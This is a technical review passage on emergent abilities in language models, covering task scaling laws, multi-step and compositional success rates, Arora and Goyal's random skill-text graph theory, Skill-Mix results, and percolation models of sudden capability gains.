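The researchers trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on code or on a mixture of code and text. Results on three tasks followed the straight line closely: the programming test HumanEval, questions about dates, and a BIG-bench task of naming films from emojis, which other researchers had cited as an emergent ability. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded in around 1 in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

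The team then predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's performance from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted a separate curve to each question because the questions differ so much in difficulty. On one HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4 percent in the smallest model to 80 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, while on another it reached only 0.8 percent. For the first series of models, they predicted an average success rate of 5.987 percent on HumanEval and measured 5.990 percent.

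That is the best of four predictions. On the film task, the same method predicted 0.31 percent against a measured 0.26, and a single curve for the whole test came closer. The forecasts extended only to models 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit. They show that growth below the usual threshold can be regular, but not that anyone can forecast a jump from models a hundred times smaller.

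Performance on some tasks improved faster than the task scaling law would give. The team tested eight BIG-bench tasks with artificial patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after four examples. On five of them, F bent downwards as models grew, which means that α was increasing. The researchers call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely for the team to judge the curve's shape. Each test had only 20 questions, so the exact curves are uncertain.

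### Does multiplying steps speed growth up or slow it down?

Several researchers had suggested that tasks with many reasoning steps cause sudden abilities. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. Suppose each step i follows the task scaling law with its own constants cᵢ and αᵢ. Multiplying the success rates adds up the exponents:

$$F(N) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$$

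The growth speed of the whole task is then a weighted average of the αᵢ. Each step's weight is its share of the sum, so steps that fail often weigh more. As models grow, the fast-improving steps stop causing failures and the weight moves to the slow ones. The average speed therefore falls towards that of the slowest step, unless all steps improve at the same speed, in which case it stays constant.

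The theorem doesn't mean that the success rate rises gently. Take two steps with cᵢN^(−αᵢ) equal to 100/n and 4/√n, where n is the model's size in some convenient unit:

| Size n | Success on both steps | Growth speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

On an ordinary graph, the success rate stays near zero and then shoots up, but on the scale of F its growth slows throughout. Hu and colleagues compare growth with the task scaling law, which itself looks like a jump on an ordinary graph. In the product argument, the whole task is compared with its separate skills.

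The different axes are only part of the explanation, because the theorem also assumes that every step follows the task scaling law, and the S-shaped skills in the first table don't. Their product grows at a speed of 0.29 on Hu's scale between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and at 1.84 between 100 billion and 1 trillion, which would count as accelerated emergence. The acceleration comes from the S-shape of the single skills, since the fourth skill on its own speeds up in much the same way. So the theorem rules out multiplication as the source of acceleration, but a task with several steps can still accelerate because its steps do.

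Hu and colleagues prefer another explanation. A model may contain several circuits, meaning groups of components that carry out a computation, and any one of them may be enough to solve the task. They call this majority voting, but their formula simply takes the success rate of the best circuit:

$$F(N) = \min_i\,(\log c_i - \alpha_i \log N)$$

Each circuit gives a straight line, and the task follows whichever line is lowest. Small models rely on a circuit that works a little but improves slowly. In larger models, a circuit that improves faster overtakes it, so the task improves faster too. The combined curve can therefore bend downwards but never upwards, which is their second theorem.

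The evidence for this explanation is thin. A formula with two circuits fitted the accelerating tasks better than a straight line, but it has four adjustable constants where the line has two, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. The team never looked for the circuits inside the models and describes its test as superficial. If the explanation is right, it makes forecasting harder, because measurements taken before the faster circuit takes over might not reveal it.

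### When failures are not independent

Whether independence matters depends on how similar the skills are in reliability. The success rate on the whole task can't be higher than the reliability of the weakest skill or lower than one minus the sum of the failure rates. With four skills at 70 percent each, multiplying the rates gives 24 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percent. With three skills at 99 percent and one at 20, multiplying gives 19 percent, and the true rate must be between 17 and 20 percent. When one step is much harder than the rest, success on the task depends mostly on that step, so a forecaster needs to know which step it is and how fast it improves.

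Failures can coincide on the same questions, as with the tokens of a long answer, and multiplying the average reliabilities then underestimates the success rate. Long tasks bring a different kind of dependence, in which one mistake leads to the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that AI agents in software engineering took a wrong step 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

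An agent with the software engineering rates has a 22 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, since only the 3 percent error rate applies before the first mistake. In the long run, it would get about 4.8 percent of its steps wrong, but putting that average into the product formula gives a 9 percent chance, which is too low.

Part of the difference between the two rates may come from hard tasks, which produce more mistakes of every kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem for observational studies in general. Task difficulty can't explain the similar effect in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, because they inserted the mistakes themselves.

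The product formula also assumes that every mistake makes the task fail, but an agent may be able to repair some. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this using the rates at which an agent introduces errors (q), repairs them (r) and fails because of them (b). An error then causes failure with probability b/(r + b). If q is 3 percent per step, r is 30 percent and b is 10 percent, the agent gets through 100 steps about half the time, compared with 5 percent if every error caused failure. Success on long tasks can therefore jump because models get better at noticing mistakes, even if they make just as many. But *Locating Hidden Failures* found that agents still rarely catch their first mistake, and that the last step looked correct in 84.1 percent of failed runs.

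### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) proposed a simple check of the formula, which is to chain two problems and subtract the product of the separate accuracies from the accuracy on the pair. *R-Horizon* (2025) extends the idea to longer chains of mathematics problems, in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. A model passes only if it gets every answer right. The last column here raises the single-problem score to the power of the chain's length:

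| Model and test | One problem | Chain length | Whole chain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 69.2% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 29.2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 24.6% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 11.8% | 59% |

AIME is an American school competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The comparison is approximate because the chains use only problems with whole-number answers. Even so, the same Qwen model came close to the product on one year's competition and fell far below it on the next year's. The models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems, often stopped before the end, and seldom went back to check earlier answers.

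Only some agents fall short of the product on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2 percent of tasks about four times as long as the short ones, where the product predicts 33.0 percent. But the average over ten models was 76.3 percent on the short tasks and 50.5 percent on the longer ones, above the predicted 34 percent. The paper attributes the shortfalls to positively correlated errors. That explanation is doubtful, because positive correlation raises the chance that all the steps succeed if each step stays as reliable as before. A shortfall suggests that steps become less reliable in longer tasks.

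A stricter test uses only questions where the model can do every part separately, so failures on the parts can't explain failures on the combined task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed the combined task in 72 percent of such cases. The 405-billion-parameter model failed in 39 percent, no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. Reasoning before answering helped more. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed in 18 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for the company's GPT-4o.

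That improvement isn't universal. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests problems that combine one step of common sense with one of arithmetic. Reasoning models lost as much accuracy as other models did when the steps were combined, with an average gap of 29 percent. Some gaps of this kind come from grading errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a gap in 33 to 48 percent of problem families, depending on the model, and in 24 to 37 percent after removing faulty grades.

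A training experiment in *R-Horizon* provides the clearest evidence that models have to learn to combine skills. Further training on single problems raised R1-Qwen-7B's score on single MATH500 problems from 93.6 to 95.6 percent but lowered its score on chains of eight problems from 11.8 to 8.4 percent. Training on chains of four raised the score on chains of eight to 50.6 percent, with a single-problem score of 94.6 percent. Tests of the separate skills would have shown almost none of the gain on chains.

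## Skills and texts as a random graph

Arora and Goyal derive a guarantee about individual skills and combinations of skills from the loss alone, even though a scaling law contains no term for either. They assume that the loss on new text falls as the scaling law predicts, without modeling the training process, and then ask how badly a model with a given loss can still do on individual skills.

### Texts on one side, skills on the other

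The theory treats language as a huge collection of texts, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. One side of the graph contains these texts and the other contains skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. A text is linked to a skill if a reader needs that skill to understand the text. Each text is linked to k skills, drawn at random from the full set. The proof only counts links, so it doesn't require a list of the skills.

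To test understanding, the theory adds cloze questions to each text. These are multiple-choice questions that a human reader can answer with certainty, such as who feared violence in the sentence about the councilmen. The model has to choose the answer but not predict the question.

A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of that skill's texts that it answers correctly. Arora and Goyal count a text as wrong if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. If the average loss per text is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of the texts can be wrong, because any more would push the average above δ. A wrong text counts against all k of its skills, even if only one of them caused the mistake.

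Arora and Goyal make the connection to the scaling law by assuming that the average loss on cloze questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of the excess loss on ordinary next-word prediction. They prove a weaker result, that if the excess loss at one position is ε, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But that question asks which of two long lists contains the next word, which is very different from testing whether the model understands pronouns.

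### Why the average is not enough

If a model gets 10 percent of the texts wrong, the share of wrong texts per skill, averaged over all skills, is also 10 percent. The model could be fairly good at everything, or excellent at most skills and terrible at a few. Which texts it gets wrong depends on what it learned in training, which the theory doesn't describe. Arora and Goyal therefore allow the wrong texts to be any set of the right size, including the one that causes the most errors in some group of skills.

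Random links between skills and texts limit how many skills a model can fail completely at a given error rate. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of texts wrong. If each text needed only one skill, the model could fail on every text for 10 percent of the skills. If each text needs eight, failing on every text for just 1.3 percent of the skills produces the same error rate. The other seven skills in each of those texts are a random selection, so most of the errors are spread across the whole list of skills.

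In the proof, let N₁ be the number of texts, N₂ the number of skills and θ the share of texts that are wrong. Let Y be any set of θN₁ wrong texts, and Z any set containing a share α of the skills. Each text links to k skills, so Y has kθN₁ links, and by chance a share α of them should end in Z. Call the pair (Y, Z) bad if the actual share is at least βα, for some β greater than 1. In a bad pair, the skills in Z have an average error share of at least βθ.

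A union bound adds up the probability of a bad pair over every possible choice of Y and Z. If the total is close to zero, the graph almost certainly contains no bad pair, and it no longer matters which texts the model gets wrong. The total is roughly

$$\underbrace{2^{H(\theta)N_1}}_{\text{choices of }Y}\times\underbrace{2^{H(\alpha)N_2}}_{\text{choices of }Z}\times\underbrace{2^{-k\theta N_1 D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)}}_{\text{probability that one pair is bad}}$$

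where

$$H(\theta)=-\theta\log_2\theta-(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

H is the binary entropy, which measures how many subsets contain a given share of the items. D is the relative entropy, which measures how unlikely it is that a share p of random links hits a target when each link hits it with probability q.

The theory assumes far fewer skills than texts. With 10,000 skills and a billion texts, the exponent for the choices of Z is at most 0.00001 N₁, which is negligible next to the other two. The number of skills therefore drops out. The total is close to zero if

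$$D(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > \frac{H(\theta)}{k\theta}$$

This is equivalent to the condition in Arora and Goyal's Theorem 8. When it holds, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error share of at most βθ, whichever texts are wrong.

If θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the guarantee covers 80 percent of the skills, and H(0.1) is 0.469. With k = 8, the right-hand side is 0.469/0.8 = 0.586. The relative entropy D(βα‖0.2) reaches that value at βα = 0.613, which gives β = 3.07 and an error share of at most about 0.31. With k = 16, the right-hand side is 0.293, βα is 0.485, and the error share is at most about 0.24.

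Two other limits help in judging these. Averaging alone gives a limit of 0.5, because if a fifth of the skills had a higher error share, the overall average would exceed 10 percent. One can also calculate the true worst case for a large graph, in which the wrong texts are the 10 percent that use the most skills from some chosen fifth of the list.

| Skills per text | Limit from averaging alone | Limit from Theorem 8 | True worst case |
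|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | No better than averaging | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The theorem improves on averaging only when texts mix many skills. Arora and Goyal conclude that, at equal loss, complex text should teach skills better than simple text. They knew of no study that had measured scaling laws separately for texts of different quality.

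The theorem is useful only when θ is fairly low. With k = 8, it guarantees nothing for 80 percent of the skills until θ falls to about 0.4. The original Chinchilla constants put that model's excess loss at about 0.25 per token. If its loss on cloze questions were the same, θ could be as high as 0.5, and the theorem would still guarantee nothing for those skills.

### From single skills to pairs

Arora and Goyal extend the guarantee to combinations of skills by joining texts at random, which they call tensorization. If a model has an average loss of δ per text, it gets up to a fraction 2δ of the texts wrong. When the texts are joined in pairs, the average loss doubles to 2δ, so the model gets up to a fraction 4δ of the joined texts wrong. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, which can be grouped into k random pairs.

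If the model is scaled up until its loss is δ/2, it gets at most a fraction 2δ of the joined texts wrong. Each joined text is linked to k pairs of skills, so Theorem 8 gives pairs of skills the same guarantee it gave single skills at loss δ. Similarly, dividing the loss by four gives that guarantee to groups of four skills.

The excess loss roughly halves each time parameters and data both grow tenfold, so the guarantee extends to pairs of skills after one such increase, groups of four after two, and groups of eight after three. Each increase multiplies the compute required by about a hundred.

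The result is weaker than it sounds, because the two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a joined text. With k = 8, slightly more than half of random pairs are split this way, and the skills in a random group of eight almost never come from a single text. A model could satisfy the guarantee by handling unrelated passages one after another, which most people wouldn't call combining skills.

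The theory covers combining skills within a single text, but mostly through its definitions. It scores each text as a whole, so the average error share is the same for single skills, pairs and any group of up to k skills. The theory assumes that a model that understands a text with eight skills has combined all eight. Combinations appear at almost the same scale as single skills partly because the theory never tests a skill on its own.

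Arora and Goyal also use tensorization to tighten the guarantee for single skills, but their formula can't be right over the whole range they give. With θ = 0.1 and texts joined in groups of ten, it would limit nearly every skill to an error share of about 10 percent, whichever texts were wrong. But in the worst case for k = 8, a fifth of the skills have an error share of 23 percent. This problem with the formula doesn't affect Theorem 8.

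### Combinations that the training data cannot contain

Arora and Goyal use the term "slingshot generalization" for the way a model's competence seems to improve, as its loss falls, beyond what standard theories of generalisation would allow. Their main example is competence at combinations of skills that the model has never seen.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" gives the example of a list of 10,000 skills and a model that became reasonably good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be about as good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such groups. Even if each of the 10 trillion tokens began a new text with 16 skills, the training data would contain fewer than one in ten billion of these groups. The larger model must therefore handle combinations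 it didn't see in training.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it depends mostly on the scaling law. In this theory, nearly every new text contains a new combination of skills, so a model whose loss keeps falling on new text is already handling new combinations. The theory assumes this ability based on measurements of the loss and doesn't explain how a network acquires it.

### Skill-Mix

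In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, tested whether chatbots can combine skills on demand. They compiled 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and the logical rule modus ponens, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that used all the skills. The test isn't easy for people either; the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for a question with four skills.

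A text earned one point for each skill it used correctly, and one point each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The models had three attempts at each of 100 combinations, and the best attempt counted. The table below shows the share of combinations on which each model earned full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader. The last column shows the share of the four skills that the model used correctly, counted as zero if the text failed on topic, sense or length.

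| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | Share of skills used, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 23% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | Not tested | 45% |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | Not tested | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 88% |

When only full marks on four skills count, the ability appears suddenly with GPT-4. The change looks smaller when measured by the share of skills used, because weaker models already used about half of them. All-or-nothing scoring has the same effect in arithmetic, where it makes accuracy on long answers appear to jump.

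The results fit the theory's prediction that larger models can combine more skills, but they can't confirm the rate it predicts. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4. The LLaMA-2 models all had the same training data, so only the parameter term of the loss shrinks between them. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters with 2 trillion tokens cuts the excess loss by about 30 percent, not by half. Skill-Mix also tests writing, whereas the theory is about answering questions on existing texts. Size also predicted performance poorly across model families. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, never got full marks with three skills, while Xwin-LM, with 70 billion, did so 22 percent of the time.

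The scores also depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2 70B gave itself full marks on 40 percent of four-skill combinations, compared with 0 percent when GPT-4 graded it. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found GPT-4 more reliable. But human graders weren't a clear standard, since five researchers' grades differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

Yu and colleagues also tried to show that GPT-4 produces combinations of skills it hadn't seen in training. They made the test stricter by removing the 17 most common skills and giving no credit for a skill that the text named. From the frequency of the remaining skills and topics in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they estimated that RedPajama contains at most 7 percent of the combinations of five skills and a topic, and at most 0.1 percent of those with six skills. GPT-4 got full marks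 on 12 percent of the combinations with five skills and 8 percent of those with six. If the estimates are right, at least two fifths of its successes with five skills were new combinations, as were nearly all of those with six.

The result for five skills is fragile. Yu and colleagues appear to have filtered their existing results by dropping every combination that contained any of 17 skills. That would leave only about 39 of 100 random combinations, so a score of 12 percent would mean about five successes. The estimate also assumes that skills occur independently, which the team could check only for pairs. A later paper by much of the same team puts the estimate at 11 percent, just below GPT-4's score, for a training set of 2 trillion tokens. The case for six skills has a much wider margin but rests on even fewer successes.

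That later paper, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a small model can learn to combine skills without being made larger. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each using one to three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared only one at a time in the training texts.

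With three of these skills, LLaMA-2's rate of full marks rose from 4 to 37 percent and Mistral's from 8 to 49 percent. With four, which no fine-tuning text combined, LLaMA-2's rate rose from 1 to 9 percent and Mistral's from 1 to 26 percent. Training on single skills raised LLaMA-2's three-skill rate only from 4 to 5 percent. The improvement also appeared when Claude 3 Opus did the grading, so it wasn't just GPT-4 favouring its own style. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the theory doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that a model can't combine more skills than its training texts do. The results also mean that a small amount of training data can greatly change the size at which a model starts to combine three skills.

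In more recent tests, models still do worse when they have to combine skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) compared accuracy on single-skill tasks with accuracy on the same kind of question inside a long task that mixes several skills. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percent for every frontier model, with the largest drop in planning. It fell further for smaller models.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed simple tasks and their combinations through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combined task was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form and write it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. This fits the idea that models tend to learn combinations later, but "no earlier" includes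 ties, so the result doesn't measure the delay the theory predicts.

### A gradual guarantee

The theorem's guarantee improves steadily as the loss repeatedly halves. With k = 8, the limit on the error share for 80 percent of the skills falls from 0.56 at θ = 0.2 to 0.31 at θ = 0.1 and 0.16 at θ = 0.05. This is consistent with the "slow emergence" that Arora and Goyal say experiments show for most tasks. Their theory explains why many skills and combinations should improve together as the loss falls, but gives no reason to expect any of them to improve abruptly.

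The limit doesn't rule out sudden improvement either, because a single skill's error share can change in any way below it. For example, a skill's error share could stay at 0.3 while the limit falls from 0.56 to 0.31, and then drop almost to zero. Arora and Goyal describe their results as lower bounds on improvement and expect that real models may do better.

The skills outside the guarantee matter more to anyone worried about one particular ability. The theorem allows a fifth of the skills to be exceptions and gives no way to identify them. It can account for skills that occur at different frequencies, and Arora and Goyal infer that common skills should improve sooner, but it has no measure of how hard a skill is to learn. If a rare and difficult skill is one of the exceptions, good average performance does not show whether the model has learned it.

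Random links are also a strong assumption. Texts on organic chemistry share many skills that few other texts need. If a specialised subject makes up 5 percent of all texts, a model with θ = 0.05 could get every text on it wrong and have no competence in the skills that only this subject uses. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of texts, with random links inside each one, but their theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls within a cluster, which a forecast for a specialised ability would need.

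The theory doesn't define its list of skills, which makes it general but hard to test. Nobody knows how many skills a typical text needs, and the theory's guarantee depends strongly on that number. Researchers can test a list they choose themselves, as the Skill-Mix team did, but they can't check whether it matches the skills in the theory.

A similar graph can produce a sharp threshold if one adds a learning process. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) assumes a learner that can pick up a new skill only from a text whose other skills it already knows. Each skill it learns makes other texts usable, and it learns further skills from these. When texts need an average of five skills, few have just one unfamiliar skill at the start, so the learner makes little progress with fewer than about 2.5 training texts per skill. Above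 that ratio, it learns most of the skills in a chain reaction, and its error rate on new texts drops sharply.

The sudden improvement here comes from the learning rule, which Arora and Goyal deliberately left out. Whether real networks learn this way is a separate question. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, also object that this threshold is in the number of texts per skill, while Wei and colleagues defined emergence by model size.

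## Percolation: when scattered knowledge becomes connected

In the model by Liao and colleagues, a learning rule causes the chain reaction, but a random graph can have a threshold without one. If links appear at random between many points, a single large cluster forms once the number of links passes a certain value. Percolation theory describes this change, and several researchers have used it to explain sudden abilities. They propose that a neural network collects isolated facts for a long time without being able to relate them, and then a modest number of further facts connects most of them.

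### How a giant component appears

Suppose we add links between random pairs of ten points, one at a time. Two points are connected if some path of links leads from one to the other. The first link connects one pair. After eight links, the points might form two separate clusters of five, with 10 connected pairs in each. A ninth link from one cluster to the other would then connect all 45 pairs, adding 25 connected pairs where the first eight links together had added 20.

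In a large graph, such mergers produce a giant component, a single cluster that holds a fixed share of all points. Let c be the mean degree, which is the average number of links per point, and γ the share of points in the giant component. A point lies outside it only if none of its links leads into it. In a graph of n points, any given other point is both linked to this one and in the giant component with probability cγ/n. The chance that this is true of none of them is about (1 − cγ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−cγ) as n grows. So

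$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma}$$

Zero always solves this equation, and it is the only solution up to c = 1. Above 1 there is also a positive solution, which is 18 percent at c = 1.1 and 80 percent at c = 2. The percolation threshold is therefore a mean degree of 1. Even in an infinite graph, γ grows continuously from zero, and only its slope changes abruptly at the threshold.

In a finite graph, this corner is rounded. At the threshold, the largest cluster contains on the order of n^(2/3) points, which is roughly a tenth of a graph with 1,000 points and a hundredth of one with a million. In a small graph, the curve therefore starts to rise before c reaches 1, and where it starts varies from one random graph to the next.

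### A definition of emergence in three parts

Lubana and colleagues wanted a definition of emergence that requires more than a steep curve, because unrelated mechanisms can all produce one. They call a capability emergent, as data, compute or parameters grow, if it meets three conditions:

- Performance on a task that requires the capability improves nonlinearly.
- Several tasks improve nonlinearly at the same time.
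- The model acquires a structure that underlies the data and is instrumental to the capability, and progress on the capability goes together with learning that structure.

The third condition comes from physics, where researchers explain a sudden change in a material by finding a structure that forms at that moment, such as the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal. They then look for a quantity, called an order parameter, that measures the structure. Lubana and colleagues hope to do the same for neural networks. If a group of tasks improves together, researchers could guess what the tasks share, build a test for it, and use the test to tell when another training run is about to improve.

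The definition rules out a rise in score on a single exam that comes only from exact-match scoring. But "nonlinearly" is a weak requirement, since any curve that isn't straight meets it, and whether a curve is straight depends on the axes. The definition therefore depends mostly on its third condition, and the term "structure" is deliberately left informal.

### An artificial language and three phases of learning

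Lubana and colleagues tested the idea by building a language whose structures they knew. A grammar generates sequences of parts of speech, such as subject, adverb, verb, preposition and object. Type constraints limit which words can fill each position. In English, for example, "the telephone walked" is grammatical but breaks a type constraint, because telephones can't walk.

The language has 10 classes, each with its own 90 entities (subjects and objects) and 1,800 descriptive properties. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences use only 15 percent of these pairs. The language also has 200 verbs, which are valid only with certain subjects and objects.

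The team trained a small two-layer transformer on three tasks. In 80 percent of the training examples, the task was to write any valid sentence. In another 10 percent it was to put scrambled words back in order, and in the last 10 percent it was to write a sentence containing given words. Each training iteration used 128 newly generated sentences, so the network almost never saw a sentence twice. Progress over iterations therefore also shows the effect of more data. The results are averages over three runs.

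The network learned in three phases:

| Phase | Starts at about | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100 iterations | Sentences become grammatical, and more words land in the right place when unscrambling |
| Verbs | 1,000 iterations | Correct matching of subject, verb and object goes from almost zero to perfect |
| Properties | 10,000 iterations | Correct matching of entities and properties starts to rise from slightly above 10 percent |

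With ten classes, a network choosing properties at random would score 10 percent. In the last phase, the network's score rose to 30–35 percent, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of iterations. Unscrambling and writing with given words improved shortly after the verb phase began, mostly on sentences that don't need knowledge of properties. Both improved again shortly after the property phase began. Metrics that give partial credit showed the same changes.

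The experiment meets all three conditions of the definition, but percolation is meant to explain only the property phase, the least abrupt of the three phases. The steep jump in the verb phase happened just as the network's grammar reached its best level, and it came at the same point in training even when the team varied the number of properties.

### The threshold for linking entities to properties

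Lubana and colleagues use a graph to represent what the network has seen. The graph links each entity to the properties that have appeared with it in a training sentence. If "man" and "lawyer" have both appeared with "tall", and "man" has also appeared with "walk", a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walk". A learner that follows such paths can accept "the lawyer walked" without having seen it.

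To find the threshold, suppose each possible link exists with probability p, and write |E| and |K| for the numbers of entities and properties. Start from an entity and follow a link to a property. That property has about p|E| links to other entities, and each of those has about p|K| links to further properties. Every round trip therefore multiplies the number of properties reached by p²|E||K|. Below 1, the search dies out, and above 1 it can spread through the graph. The threshold is

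$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}, \qquad \text{links needed} = p_c\,|E||K| = \sqrt{|E||K|}$$

One class has 90 × 1,800 = 162,000 possible links and needs about 402 of them, or 0.25 percent. Most properties still have no link at all at that point. Above the threshold, the shares of entities (u) and properties (v) in the giant component follow a two-sided version of the earlier equation:

$$u = 1-e^{-p|K|v}, \qquad v = 1-e^{-p|E|u}$$

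For one class, ignoring the effects of finite size, this gives:

| Links seen | Pairs seen directly | Entities in giant component | Properties in giant component | Pairs connected by a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 604 | 0.4% | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 0.5% | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,610 | 1% | Nearly 100% | 59% | 59% |

When the number of links doubles from 402 to 805, a learner that only memorises pairs would go from covering 0.25 percent of the pairs to 0.5 percent, while a learner that follows every path would go from almost none to a third.

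### How well the prediction matched

If each iteration adds new links at a steady rate, the property phase should begin at a time proportional to the square root of |K|. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, so the phase should start 1.6 times later at the largest number than at the smallest. They divided the number of iterations by different powers of |K| and looked for the power that made the curves for different languages turn upwards at the same place.

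For matching properties to entities, the best power was 0.5, as the theory predicts. It was also 0.5 with 1,800 entities instead of 900, and with 2 classes instead of 10. The times at which the network learned grammar and verbs didn't depend on the number of properties, as one would expect if these are separate structures.

Unscrambling sentences about properties didn't fit the theory's prediction. The start of improvement moved with a power of about 1.5, or a factor of 4.2 over the same range, and the power was close to 2 with 1,800 entities. The team can't explain this but suspects an interaction with other things the network has to learn. The theory predicted when the network's knowledge of properties would start to improve, but not when its performance on a task that uses this knowledge would.

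The match is also less exact than a power of 0.5 suggests. The team judged it by how well the curves overlapped, and for some metrics also rescaled the vertical axis. For the average probability of a valid property, powers between 0.5 and 1 gave similar overlaps, but the turning points fit 0.5 better.

The predicted starting time is a harder test than the predicted shift. About a quarter of the sentences describe properties, so the network sees around 3.2 pairs per class in each iteration and reaches the threshold of 402 different pairs per class after about 126 iterations. The property phase began around iteration 10,000, after about 80 times as many iterations. By then the network had seen about 17,800 different pairs per class, 44 times the threshold.

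One possible reason is that a network doesn't learn a pair the first time it appears. In a separate calculation, Lubana and colleagues assume that a pair must appear at least four times. The number of pairs that have appeared four times reaches 402 after about 7,300 iterations, which is close to the observed start. But on that assumption, the start would scale with the number of properties to the power of about 0.85 instead of 0.5, because each pair also repeats less often when there are more properties. Over the range tested, the start would move by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.6. So this simple account can match either the time of the start or how it shifts with the number of properties, but not both.

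### Combining skills along a path

Nayak and Varshney apply the same idea to skills. Their main assumption is that composition is transitive, meaning that if the training data contain enough texts combining skill A with skill B, and enough combining B with C, the model can also combine A with C. Two skills are then compatible whenever a path connects them.

In Nayak and Varshney's theory, a model first learns concepts from texts, by the same kind of chain reaction that Liao and colleagues describe, and then acquires skills from concepts. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. For a given compute budget, a model that is too small can't hold enough concepts, while one that is too large is trained on too few texts to learn all the concepts it could hold. Nayak and Varshney show that it is best to increase parameters and data in equal proportion,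 which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment. Since the two grow together, a threshold in the data is also a threshold in model size, which answers Nayak and Varshney's own objection to the earlier theory.

Two skills get a direct link once enough different pairs of their concepts have occurred together in texts. If a task needs m skills, the model succeeds whenever all of them lie in the giant component, so

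$$\text{success rate} \ge \gamma^m$$

For a task with five skills, the equation for γ gives:

| Links per skill (c) | Share in giant component (γ) | Guaranteed success, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

At c = 1.1, the giant component already exists, but the guaranteed success rate is only about one in 6,000. An ordinary test would show no successes until c was well past the threshold. The guaranteed rate rises from 1 to 50 percent as c goes from about 1.3 to 2.3. How much larger a model must be to achieve that rise depends on how fast new links form, which follows from assumptions about texts and concepts that nobody has measured.

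Skills also come in levels. A link between two advanced skills requires the model to have all the prerequisites of both at the level below. If each skill has three prerequisites and 80 percent of the lower level is in its giant component, the probability of a link shrinks to 0.8⁶, about a quarter, so higher levels connect later.

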